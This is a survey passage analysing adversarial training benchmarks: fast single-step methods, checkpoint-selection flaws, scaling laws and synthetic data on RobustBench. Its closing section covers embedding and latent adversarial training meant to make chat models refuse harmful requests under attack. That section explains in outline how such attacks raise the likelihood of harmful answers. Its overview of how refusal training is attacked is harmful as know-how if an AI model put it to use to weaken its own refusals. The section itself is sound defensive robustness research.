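- Training lasts 100 epochs at ε = 8/255, with batches of 128 and label smoothing of 0.4, on the dataset's own training pictures only.
- After training, the evaluator keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out pictures (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet).
- The tests are PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack, and the constraint-relaxation (CR) attack. Each result is the average of three seeds.

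The table lists 13 of the 21 entries. SSAT is the benchmark's name for Kim and colleagues' method of training on the nearest error. FGSM-RS-CS is a 2023 variant of RS-FGSM designed to make training converge more smoothly.

| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | PGD-50, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Minutes, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, averaged weights | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |
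| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 49 | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 55.82% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 44 | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% |
| GAT | 85.10% | 53.81% | 49.15 ± 0.15% | 48 | 22.06 ± 0.08% | 11.33 ± 0.06% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.12% | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 30 | 26.20 ± 0.26% | 18.74 ± 0.11% |
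| GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| Free-AT | 75.20% | 48.83% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 33 | 21.76 ± 0.25% | 13.51 ± 0.12% |
| PGD-AT | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 116 | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% |
| RS-FGSM | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
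| SSAT | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33 ± 1.55% | 35 | 18.83 ± 0.73% | 11.94 ± 0.12% |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 47.19% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 49 | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% |

### How the test attack changes the ranking

Under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10, LIET leads averaged PGD-AT by 1.8 points, and six other fast methods also score higher than PGD-AT. Under AutoAttack, which is a stronger test, averaged PGD-AT comes first and LIET trails it by 0.5 points. Averaged PGD-AT drops 3.7 points between the two tests, and LIET drops 6.0. All 19 fast methods drop at least 4.4 points on this dataset, so a comparison that relies on PGD makes them look better relative to multi-step training than they are.

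Among the methods whose three runs agree, SSAT loses the most accuracy, falling from 51.46% under PGD-50 to 38.33% under AutoAttack. It leads PGD-AT without weight averaging by 5 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 6 under AutoAttack. Going from 10 PGD steps to 50 lowered SSAT's accuracy by less than a point, so adding steps would not have revealed the problem. The CR attack, which also follows gradients but targets one wrong class at a time, reduced accuracy to 38.32%. SSAT's gradients were therefore usable, but PGD on the cross-entropy loss used them poorly.

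### Which networks have averaged weights

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT. Whether they do depends on which of the paper's two PGD-AT entries they are compared with. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 14 of the 19 fast methods score higher than PGD-AT without weight averaging, and Free-AT ties with it. None scores higher than PGD-AT with weight averaging, which is 6.2 points more robust than the version without it.

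They describe every method in the protocol as using weight averaging, but this cannot be literally true, because PGD-AT appears both with and without it. Based on the memory figures, plain PGD-AT is probably the only entry without averaging, though only the published configuration files could confirm this. Averaging requires a second copy of the weights. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD-AT used 1.30 gigabytes, while averaged PGD-AT and plain FGSM both used 1.39, and no fast method used less than 1.39. The pattern is the same on the other two datasets.

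If a fast method uses weight averaging, comparing it with plain PGD-AT combines the benefit of averaging with that of the method itself. The fair comparison is with PGD-AT that also uses weight averaging. The best fast methods come within half a point of that baseline on CIFAR-10 in about 40% of the training time.

Averaging may not account for the whole 6.2 points. For a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT and no averaging, other groups' results range from 44.28% (Gonçalves and colleagues) to 46.74% (Wang and colleagues), so the benchmark's 44.33% is at the low end. Robust overfitting, which averaging can reduce but not prevent, could also have lowered that figure.

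### Collapses that checkpoint selection can hide

Choosing the checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy discards whatever happened later in the run, so a method can collapse midway through training and still score respectably.

When Pan repeated plain FGSM training under the benchmark's protocol, every run collapsed around epoch 20. The benchmark nevertheless reports 37.28% AutoAttack accuracy for FGSM, with a standard deviation of only 0.30 points, which makes the method look weak but stable. The benchmark's FGSM networks probably come from checkpoints saved before the averaged weights collapsed too, which would also explain their low clean accuracy of 69.17%. Across all methods, Pan found 11 collapsed runs in the benchmark's published CIFAR-10 curves, yet no method's average in the results is near zero.

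A checkpoint can also pass the PGD-10 test after its robustness has gone. ELLE's three CIFAR-10 runs averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. If two runs were healthy and about equal, these figures put both near 47% and the remaining run near 3%. The same calculation for the other attacks gives an approximate profile of the failed run:

| Test attack | Estimated accuracy of the failed ELLE run | Estimated accuracy of the other two |
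|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 47% | 53% |
| PGD-20 | 42% | 52% |
| PGD-50 | 37% | 52% |
| CR attack | 25% | 47% |
| AutoAttack | 3% | 47% |

The failed network looked only six points worse than the others under the attack used for selection. But it lost about ten points when the attack went from 10 to 50 steps, while a properly trained network loses less than one. The large gap between its results under the CR attack and AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, suggests heavy gradient masking. Running AutoAttack on a few hundred held-out images before accepting a checkpoint would have exposed the problem.

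### Small leads and the benchmark's authors

With three runs per method and standard deviations around 0.15 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.12 points. On CIFAR-10, averaged PGD-AT leads LIET by about four standard errors and NuAT by about three, so both leads are probably real. NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI are within 0.21 points of one another, too close to rank. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET leads averaged PGD-AT by 0.11 points, or about one standard error, which is weak support for Pan and Yao's claim that LIET surpasses it. These estimates are rough because three runs give only a vague idea of the true spread.

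LIET's strong results also need confirmation from another group. The two researchers who ran the benchmark helped to develop LIET, FGSM-UAP and the CR attack. They probably knew good settings for their own methods, and they had less experience with the others they reimplemented. Using the CR attack does not seem to have favoured any method, since its results on CIFAR-10 are within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's for every method except ELLE.

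### Comparisons across perturbation budgets

The benchmark tests only ε = 8/255, close to the point where some of these methods fail. de Jorge and colleagues compared single-step methods over a wide range of budgets when they introduced N-FGSM. They trained PreActResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with three seeds, and tested them with PGD-50-10. For ZeroGrad and Kim and colleagues' method, which had no standard settings, they chose the most robust setting for each dataset and budget.

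Even with this help, Kim and colleagues' method collapsed in some conditions, as did MultiGrad. ZeroGrad avoided the collapse but was less robust than N-FGSM and GradAlign, especially at large budgets. De Jorge and colleagues found that RS-FGSM failed at a budget of about 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 6/255 on SVHN.

Teymourian and colleagues, who developed the adaptive-step method SORA, provide a good illustration of what it means to train so close to that limit. They trained RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with four networks and three seeds each. The averages and standard deviations imply the number of runs that kept their robustness:

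| Network | AutoAttack accuracy of RS-FGSM | Runs that stayed robust |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 42.48 ± 0.23% | 3 of 3 |
| SENet-18 | 27.49 ± 19.44% | 2 of 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 14.15 ± 20.01% | 1 of 3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 0 of 3 |

The first three networks are all 18-layer residual networks of similar size. The method would look stable in a paper that tested only the PreActResNet-18, and useless in one that tested only the wide network.

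They also trained four methods at several budgets on CIFAR-10. The figures below are accuracies under PGD-10 at the budget used in training. MultiGrad's figure at 8/255 comes from their main results, because the one they list with the other budgets is identical to its AutoAttack score.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 66.44% | 48.73% | 37.54% | 29.23% |
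| SORA | 66.86% | 48.64% | 37.32% | 27.12% |
| MultiGrad | 66.49% | 48.22% | 36.65% | 0.00% |
| ATAS | 61.53% | 41.91% | 12.08% | 8.86% |

N-FGSM, SORA and MultiGrad are almost equally robust at 4/255 and 8/255, but MultiGrad collapses at 16/255, which its results at the smaller budgets don't predict. At 16/255, SORA is 2.1 points less robust than N-FGSM but has 6.5 points more clean accuracy (67.66% against 61.20%). All the robust accuracies would be lower under AutoAttack, especially at the larger budgets.

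The ranking can also change when only the test budget changes. Teymourian and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 networks at budgets from 3/255 to 17/255. TRADES trailed PGD-10 training by 1.5 points at 3/255 but led it by 3.1 points at 17/255. GradAlign was more robust than N-FGSM at 3/255 (71.61% against 69.08%) but less robust at 17/255 (10.49% against 14.21%).

### Comparisons across datasets

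NuAT and GAT do well on CIFAR-10 and badly on datasets with more classes. NuAT has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any fast method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10, but the lowest of any entry on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, GAT has 4.4 points more clean accuracy than LIET and 0.8 points less robust accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, its robust accuracy is little more than half of LIET's.

NuAT probably failed on CIFAR-100 because it was poorly tuned. Teymourian and colleagues found that NuAT's usual penalty weight of 4 made training collapse on datasets with many classes. With a weight of 1, a ResNet-18 reached 22.19% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100, slightly above N-FGSM's 21.81% in the same tests. NuAT's accuracy still depended heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10, it reached 45.90% with a PreActResNet-18 but averaged 18.60% with a ResNet-18, which differs mainly in the order of operations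 within each block.

The same study tests more kinds of data than the benchmark. Besides the usual datasets, it includes two medical ones, PathMNIST (tissue images) and TissueMNIST (greyscale images of kidney cells in eight classes). Teymourian and colleagues used ε = 3/255 for TissueMNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets. The table shows average AutoAttack accuracies for the PreActResNet-18.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
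|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 42.48% | 0.00% | 14.95% | 1.03% | 0.12% |
| GradAlign | 42.49% | 20.67% | 14.79% | 0.77% | 15.51% |
| ZeroGrad | 43.05% | 20.81% | 14.86% | 1.21% | 0.01% |
| MultiGrad | 43.33% | 21.45% | 15.26% | 24.94% | 15.92% |
| NuAT | 45.90% | 22.13% | 10.32% | 10.43% | 9.91% |
| N-FGSM | 43.95% | 21.75% | 15.77% | 1.90% | 48.15% |
| ELLE | 40.63% | 19.70% | 14.29% | 34.60% | 42.67% |
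| SORA | 43.83% | 21.56% | 15.38% | 35.54% | 47.06% |
| PGD-2 | 42.30% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 40.84% | 46.75% |
| PGD-10 | 46.15% | 22.88% | – | 50.70% | 48.56% |
| TRADES | 46.50% | 22.77% | – | 48.28% | 42.71% |

On PathMNIST, N-FGSM loses almost all its robustness, while SORA keeps 35.54% accuracy under attack. Several of the methods do far worse there than a network that always gives the most common label, which would score 18.64% under any attack. On the other four datasets, N-FGSM is more robust than SORA by 0.1 to 1.1 points. SORA therefore performs about as well as N-FGSM where N-FGSM works, usually with higher clean accuracy, and keeps working on a dataset where N-FGSM fails. This is a narrower result than Teymourian and colleagues claim, which is that SORA matches or surpasses the best earlier fast methods everywhere.

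SORA is not the only method to do this. ELLE's 34.60% on PathMNIST is within the variation between seeds, and with a SENet-18 ELLE averaged 39.88% against SORA's 34.76%. But with a wide network, ELLE's training degenerated until the network gave every picture the same label. Free-AT, which the benchmark ranks well below N-FGSM on ordinary photographs, reached 31.62%.

SORA also led on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes at full resolution, with 18.56% against 15.52% for N-FGSM and 17.18% for N-FGSM with the AAER penalty. Its clean accuracy was also 7.9 points higher than N-FGSM's. These figures come from one run of each method, tested on 5,000 images, so SORA's lead over AAER is 69 images, and there is no measure of variation between seeds.

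Multi-step training does much better on PathMNIST. PGD-10 beat SORA by 9 to 18 points, depending on the network. Even PGD-2 beat it by 3 to 9 points on all four convolutional networks, although Teymourian and colleagues used a weak version of PGD-2, with a random start and steps of ε/2. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that the same two steps gave 3.4 points more robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when started from zero. The PathMNIST results therefore support trying two-step PGD before any single-step method on similar data.

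TRADES was less reliable than PGD-10. With β = 6, it scored 48.28% on PathMNIST with the PreActResNet-18, but with a ResNet-18 or a SENet-18, the network ended up giving every image the same label in all three runs. A large β favours this trivial solution.

### How much tuning each method received

SORA's fixed settings gave it an advantage on PathMNIST, because Teymourian and colleagues chose them partly from results on that dataset. They did so because changing two of SORA's three parameters hardly affected results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On PathMNIST, they tried 27 combinations of settings, and accuracy under PGD-10 ranged from 19.90% to 46.85%. The other methods mostly used settings that their designers had recommended for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. TissueMNIST is a fairer test of transfer because nobody tuned any method for it, and N-FGSM was more robust than SORA there with every network.

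To check whether tuning could rescue the other methods, they searched for better PathMNIST settings:

| Method | Settings tried | PGD-10 accuracy, default setting | Best PGD-10 accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 5 | 0.78% | 8.65% |
| ZeroGrad | 5 | 5.69% | 16.42% |
| AAER | 10 | 18.84% | 32.58% |
| N-FGSM | 7 | 18.84% | 37.08% |
| ELLE | 6 | 40.52% | 44.21% |

With tuning, ELLE matches SORA's average of 43.56%, and halving N-FGSM's step closes most of its gap with SORA. Both changes lower robustness on CIFAR-10, so no single setting suited both datasets. This is good evidence that ELLE and N-FGSM need tuning for new data, which is the main argument for SORA.

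The search is less convincing as evidence that GradAlign cannot work on PathMNIST. It covered penalty weights from 0.2 to 1, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion needed 2.5 on SVHN. The best result came at 0.8, near the top of the range searched.

The AAER figures also look unreliable. Three settings that differ in one penalty weight gave exactly the same clean and robust accuracies, as if the weight had no effect. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AAER's AutoAttack accuracy of 43.96% is higher than its clean accuracy of 33.03%, which is impossible if both come from the same set of networks. On TissueMNIST, AAER and N-FGSM have identical results with two of the four networks, but this could be legitimate. AAER adds its penalty only when an attack step lowers the loss, so the two methods are the same if that never happens.

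### What the extra robustness costs

In the benchmark, N-FGSM trains on CIFAR-10 in 32 minutes and reaches 47.77% accuracy under AutoAttack. LIET takes 11 minutes more and gains 2.2 points. Averaged PGD-AT takes 74 minutes more than LIET and gains a further 0.5 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET takes about 40% longer than N-FGSM and gains 1.1 points of robustness, while averaged PGD-AT takes two and a half times as long as LIET and is no more robust.

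Pan and Yao identify the methods that no other method beats on both training time and robustness. On CIFAR-10 these are FGSM-RS-CS, FGSM-UAP, LIET, NuAT and averaged PGD-AT. FGSM-RS-CS trains fastest, and its robustness is within 2 points of the best on all three datasets. GradAlign is a poor choice by this measure because on Tiny-ImageNet it took 10 hours to train, compared with 8 for averaged PGD-AT, and was 1.9 points less robust.

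FGSM-PGI and LIET differ mainly in memory use. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI, which stores data for every training image, needed 18.6 gigabytes. LIET needed 4.6 gigabytes, about the same as plain FGSM, and was slightly more robust than FGSM-PGI.

These times cover a single training run with settings already chosen. Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method can't be called fast if every new dataset requires a search for settings. In the benchmark, three runs of LIET on CIFAR-10 take 130 minutes, longer than one run of averaged PGD-AT. N-FGSM exceeds the time of that PGD-AT run at its fourth run. A single-step method therefore saves computation only if its default settings work, or if the trainer can reuse the settings found in one search for many later runs.

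The benchmark omits an obvious competitor, two-step PGD with averaged weights. This method would take three passes per update by the usual count, compared with two for N-FGSM, and it has no penalty weight to tune. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how much of LIET's advantage over N-FGSM a second attack step would provide.

### Rankings that hold across the studies

PGD-AT's lead over N-FGSM is the most consistent result. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, PGD-AT leads by 2.7 points in the benchmark when both use averaged weights, and by 1.9 to 2.5 points across the four convolutional networks that Teymourian and colleagues trained. The two groups used very different recipes, so the similar gaps suggest that longer training and averaging help both methods about equally. On CIFAR-100 the lead is between 0.9 and 2.0 points. On TissueMNIST, with its small perturbation budget, it is at most 0.4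 points, and on PathMNIST it is at least 28 points.

N-FGSM beat RS-FGSM under AutoAttack in every comparison with a convolutional network, on all the datasets where both groups tested the two methods. It also withstands larger perturbation budgets. The exception is ViT-Small, a small vision transformer, where every fast method except NuAT scored within 0.7 points of one another on CIFAR-10 and even plain FGSM did not collapse.

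**N-FGSM and GradAlign.** On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, N-FGSM leads by 1.5 points in Teymourian and colleagues' PreActResNet-18 tests, and the two are level in the benchmark. GradAlign leads by 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 in the benchmark and trails by 0.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. GradAlign takes three to four times as long to train, and none of these differences justifies the extra time.

LIET and FGSM-PGI rank above the simpler fast methods. Both are among the four most robust entries on all three benchmark datasets under AutoAttack, and their leads over N-FGSM exceed the variation between seeds. This ranking comes from one group's experiments at one perturbation budget. There is reason for caution because N-FGSM also ranked well on every dataset in its original survey but failed on PathMNIST.

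## Larger image models and language models

The comparisons so far come mostly from small images and networks of ordinary size. SORA's single runs on ImageNet-100 used larger images but only 100 classes. In the full ImageNet dataset, an image has about 150,000 coordinates, compared with 3,072 in CIFAR, and the usual perturbation budget is 4/255. Language models differ even more from the CIFAR experiments because an attacker changes words instead of pixel values.

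### One, two and three attack steps on ImageNet

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) varied the number of attack steps used in training ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They trained with APGD, which is also part of AutoAttack, and tested with AutoAttack on 5,000 images at ε = 4/255.

| Network | Epochs | Attack steps | Passes per update | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
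|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, 29 million weights | 50 | 1 | 2 | 71.0% | 46.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 2 | 3 | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 2 | 3 | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 3 | 4 | 72.70% | 50.16% |
| ConvNeXt-B, 89 million weights | 250 | 2 | 3 | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 250 | 3 | 4 | 75.18% | 56.28% |

The second attack step increases computation by 50% and gains 1.1 points, or about 55 of the 5,000 images. The third increases computation by a further 33% and gains 35 images on the small network and 7 on the large one. Each row is a single run, so a difference of 7 images is not evidence of a gain. Singh and colleagues recommend two steps as a compromise, which agrees with the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

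The one-step result is very different from the one on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where FGSM training lost all its robustness. The smaller budget probably explains the difference better than the larger images do, because FGSM training also works on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to about 6/255.

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) explains more directly why so few steps are enough. It compared the loss that PGD reached in 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps with the loss after 200 steps, an estimate of the true maximum. On ConvNeXt and on XCiT, a variant of the vision transformer, attacks with few steps were highly effective, and more steps brought no significant advantage. The training recipe affected how easy the inner maximisation was, so the result may not hold for every network of these types.

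Vision transformers split an image into patches and combine information across them at every layer. Comparisons of step counts are less clean for transformers than for ConvNeXt, but extra steps do not seem to make up for short training. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) trained a ViT-B, a transformer with about 87 million weights, on five-step PGD for 10 epochs at 4/255. It reached 28.81% accuracy under AutoAttack, or 34.62% with changes designed for transformers. Singh and colleagues trained a ViT-B with two steps for 50 epochs and reached 50.02%. Their run took about two and a half times as many passes through the network and started from a network already trained on clean images, so the step count is only one of several differences.

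### What matters more than the step count

Singh and colleagues changed the other parts of the training recipe one at a time, and most of the changes helped more than an extra attack step. Starting from a classifier trained on clean images instead of from random weights raised the robust accuracy of a small vision transformer from 34.4% to 44.3%. For ConvNeXt-T, the same change added 4.6 points, heavy data augmentation added another 5.3, and extending training from 50 epochs to 300 added 2.0. The changes also depend on one another, since ConvNeXt training with heavy augmentation failed when it started from random weights.

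Two findings from smaller or older experiments did not hold for these networks. Rice and colleagues had seen severe robust overfitting on ImageNet, but these networks became more robust with longer training. Weight averaging had little or no effect, although it appeared to help PGD-AT considerably in the FastAT Benchmark. Heavy augmentation may explain both differences, because it makes the training images harder to memorise, which would reduce robust overfitting and leave averaging less to correct.

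A larger budget does not require training from scratch either. The ConvNeXt-B trained at 4/255 had 30.4% robust accuracy when tested at 8/255. Another 25 epochs of training at 8/255 raised this to 33.2%, compared with 28.7% for a large XCiT trained at 8/255 from scratch. Clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 71.7%.

Which of the two architectures is more robust depends on the attack. After 250 epochs of two-step training, ConvNeXt-B led ViT-B by 1.5 points under the ℓ∞ attack used in training. ViT-B led by 7.2 points against perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 2, which neither network had trained on.

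The largest ImageNet gains since then came from more data and larger networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes AdvXL, which trains first on small inputs with weak attacks, then on full-sized inputs with stronger attacks. A network with a billion weights, trained on a dataset of a billion images, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The schedule follows the same reasoning as the 2019 proposal to save strong attacks for the end of training.

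*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.54% on ImageNet with synthetic training images. The loss oscillated during training and the network then overfit, so robust overfitting can return at this scale. The half-point lead over AdvXL means little without matched budgets, networks and test images.

### Dividing a compute budget

A trainer with more compute can spend it on attack steps, a larger network, or more training pictures. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, varied all three. They trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 attack steps, with and without a million synthetic pictures, and tested them with AutoAttack. They then fitted a curve to the best accuracy at each level of compute:

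accuracy = C × compute^0.01

With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 50% to 51.2%. Debenedetti and colleagues also trained a model to predict AutoAttack accuracy from the training settings. The three most useful settings for this prediction, which did not include the number of attack steps, were synthetic data, the choice of loss and the size of the network.

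The exponent may be too pessimistic, because a million extra pictures is not many for the largest networks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used up to 100 million synthetic pictures to fit their scaling laws. Every network trained on a ten-step attack with the TRADES loss, so their results say how to divide compute between size and data but not how many steps to take. They modelled the loss as

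L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training pictures, and E the loss that remains however large both become. B and E depend on the quality of the pictures, measured by FID, a score that is lower when generated pictures resemble real ones more closely.

If the generated images are good, extra compute is best spent increasing network size (N) and dataset size (D) at about the same rate. With a hundred times more compute, the network would be about 9 times larger and the dataset about 11 times larger. With the worst generator (FID 35.54), the network would be 29 times larger and the dataset only 3.5 times larger, because the network learns little from additional poor images.

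These laws led to a better allocation of training compute. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) had set the previous record of 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, using a network with 267 million weights. With a similar amount of training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.59%. A larger network, trained on 500 million samples from 300 million distinct synthetic images plus the original data, reached 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy.

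The same laws imply that scaling will stop improving robust accuracy at about 90%. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network had misclassified. On average, the three people labelled 64% of these pictures correctly, about 25 points less than for the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled all the other test pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

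Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid, meaning that the attack had removed the object or turned it into something else. Without those pictures, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%. This is good evidence that a perturbation within the 8/255 budget can change what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, and that 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target.

The 90% figure is less certain. All three labellers belonged to the research team. The attacks were designed to fool the network, so attacks designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further. The match with the scaling law could also be partly luck. According to the law, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the record network used, and the fitted curves cover only a small part of that range.

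Neither study tests whether ten steps are a good use of compute at this scale. By the usual count of passes, switching from ten steps to two would allow 3.7 times as many training images for the same compute. The small gains from extra steps on ImageNet suggest that this might be worthwhile, but 8/255 is also closer to the perturbation sizes at which two-step training collapses.

### The leaderboard and synthetic data

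Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow since 2024. In April 2026, the 73.71% network still led RobustBench. The next entry is the same network with an extra operation called MeanSparse, which replaces internal values close to their average with that average. It scores higher on AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but ranks second because an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. The third entry is the compute-efficient network with 79 million weights. All three use ten-step training with the TRADES loss.

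Both scaling studies treat synthetic pictures as one of the main sources of robustness. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, question how much of that robustness is real. They compared pictures by their features, the internal values that a network computes from them, and report three findings:

- Synthetic pictures resemble the test pictures more closely than the original training pictures do.
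- The test pictures that benefit most from synthetic training data are those with the closest matches in it.
- Training on a small fraction of the synthetic data, such as the 1% most similar to the test pictures, can give about the same robustness as training on all of it.

They conclude that networks are in effect training on near-duplicates of the test set, and that leaderboard scores may overstate robustness to new pictures.

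The third finding is striking but not conclusive, because choosing the 1% requires the test set. It shows that test-like pictures are enough to produce the gain on those test pictures, but the remaining 99% could still be useful for others. A good generator that produces hundreds of millions of pictures of cats and ships will also produce something close to almost any cat or ship, including those in a test set collected tomorrow. If this explains the high similarity, the robustness is real for pictures of this kind. Testing on new pictures from the same source would separate the two explanations. If the benefit of synthetic data shrinks on them, the current scores are inflated.

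The amount of synthetic data is a poor predictor of how much it helps. In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table listed two networks with the same architecture. The one trained with a million synthetic images scored 31.15% against AutoAttack, and the one that used filtered training data instead scored 31.13%.

Diffusion models, which generate most of these pictures, may also help if the classifier is trained to match their internal representations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that this training complements synthetic data. A gain from matching representations would be harder to attribute to near-duplicates.

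### Perturbing words: FreeLB, SMART and R3F

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Adversarial training for language models usually perturbs the embeddings because, unlike words, they can be changed by any amount, however small. The gradient methods used for images then apply with few changes.

The first of these methods aimed at better ordinary accuracy. FreeLB, introduced by Chen Zhu and colleagues in 2019, fine-tunes a language model with a few attack steps per batch:

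1. Start from a small random perturbation δ of the embeddings.
2. Run the model forward and backward on x + δ, and keep the gradients with respect to both the weights and the embeddings.
3. Move δ a fixed distance along the embedding gradient, and shorten it if it exceeds the Euclidean budget.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 until there have been K passes, then update the weights with the average of the K weight gradients.

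Unlike Free-AT, FreeLB keeps the weights fixed during the attack, so every attack step targets the same version of the model. It needs K passes per update, one fewer than ordinary K-step PGD training.

FreeLB raised the average score of BERT-base, a small language model, from 78.3 to 79.4 on the GLUE set of language-understanding tests. For the larger RoBERTa-large, the gain was only 0.3 points, from 88.5 to 88.8. In contrast, adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers. FreeLB's perturbations are very small, which may be why they act like mild regularisation.

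SMART, a 2019 method by Haoming Jiang and colleagues, adds a smoothness penalty similar to the one in TRADES:

L(x, y) + λ · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) + KL(p(x + δ) ‖ p(x))]

Its standard settings use one attack step and a budget of only 10⁻⁵. A second penalty discourages large changes in the model's outputs from one update to the next.

R3F, published in 2020 by Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues, keeps the smoothness penalty but replaces the search for δ with random noise. It matched or beat SMART and similar methods on a range of language tasks while training much faster. For small perturbations, the expression in square brackets is approximately δᵀFδ, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in each direction of the embedding space. Random noise penalises the average sensitivity over all directions, while an attack concentrates on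 the most sensitive ones. R3F's results suggest that penalising the average is enough to improve accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

This says little about robustness, because an attacker looks for exactly the sensitive directions that noise rarely hits.

### Training against harmful requests

From 2024, researchers used the same approach to stop chat models from answering harmful requests. The inner maximisation searches for a perturbation that makes a harmful answer more likely, and the outer minimisation trains the model to refuse despite it. Searching for altered text at every update would require far more computation, because each small change of wording needs its own evaluation.

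Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues described two versions of adversarial training for language models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). Both perturb the embeddings, with ten attack steps and a budget set relative to the average length of an embedding. C-AdvUL also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. C-AdvIPO instead trains the model to make the refusal more likely than the harmful answer, and limits how far the relative likelihood of the two may move from that in the original model. Both versions made models with 2 to 7 billion weights more robust to text attacks not used in training.

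Latent adversarial training also perturbs the hidden activations, the values that pass from layer to layer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) used a targeted form in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. For a harmful request x with a refusal r and a harmful answer h, a simplified version of their training loss is

−½ log p(r | x, δ) − ½ log(1 − p(h | x, δ)) + 1.5 × (loss on harmless conversations)

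Suppose the perturbation raises the probability of a token in the harmful answer from 0.1 to 0.9. The logarithm in the second term then grows from 0.11 to 2.30, so the cases where the attack succeeded have the most influence on the training updates. The weights in the formula come from the released code for Llama 2, a chat model by Meta. That code takes 16 attack steps, perturbs the embeddings and four deeper layers, and limits each token's perturbation to a Euclidean length of 6 at each layer.

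The last term is there because a model that refuses everything would minimise the other two. As an alternative, Sheshadri and colleagues also used a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs on harmless requests close to the original model's. TRADES has a similar useless solution if its penalty weight is too large. A report of a chat model's robustness therefore needs to include how often it refuses harmless requests, just as a report of an image model's robustness needs to include clean accuracy.

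The perturbation budget has a different meaning for language models trained on perturbed embeddings. An attacker who can change an image's pixels by up to 8/255 can produce any perturbation allowed in training with that budget. A chat user cannot send a perturbed embedding, and the embeddings of real words may lie far outside the training budget. Embedding perturbations are therefore a training method, and every test against text attacks measures how well the robustness they produce transfers to text.

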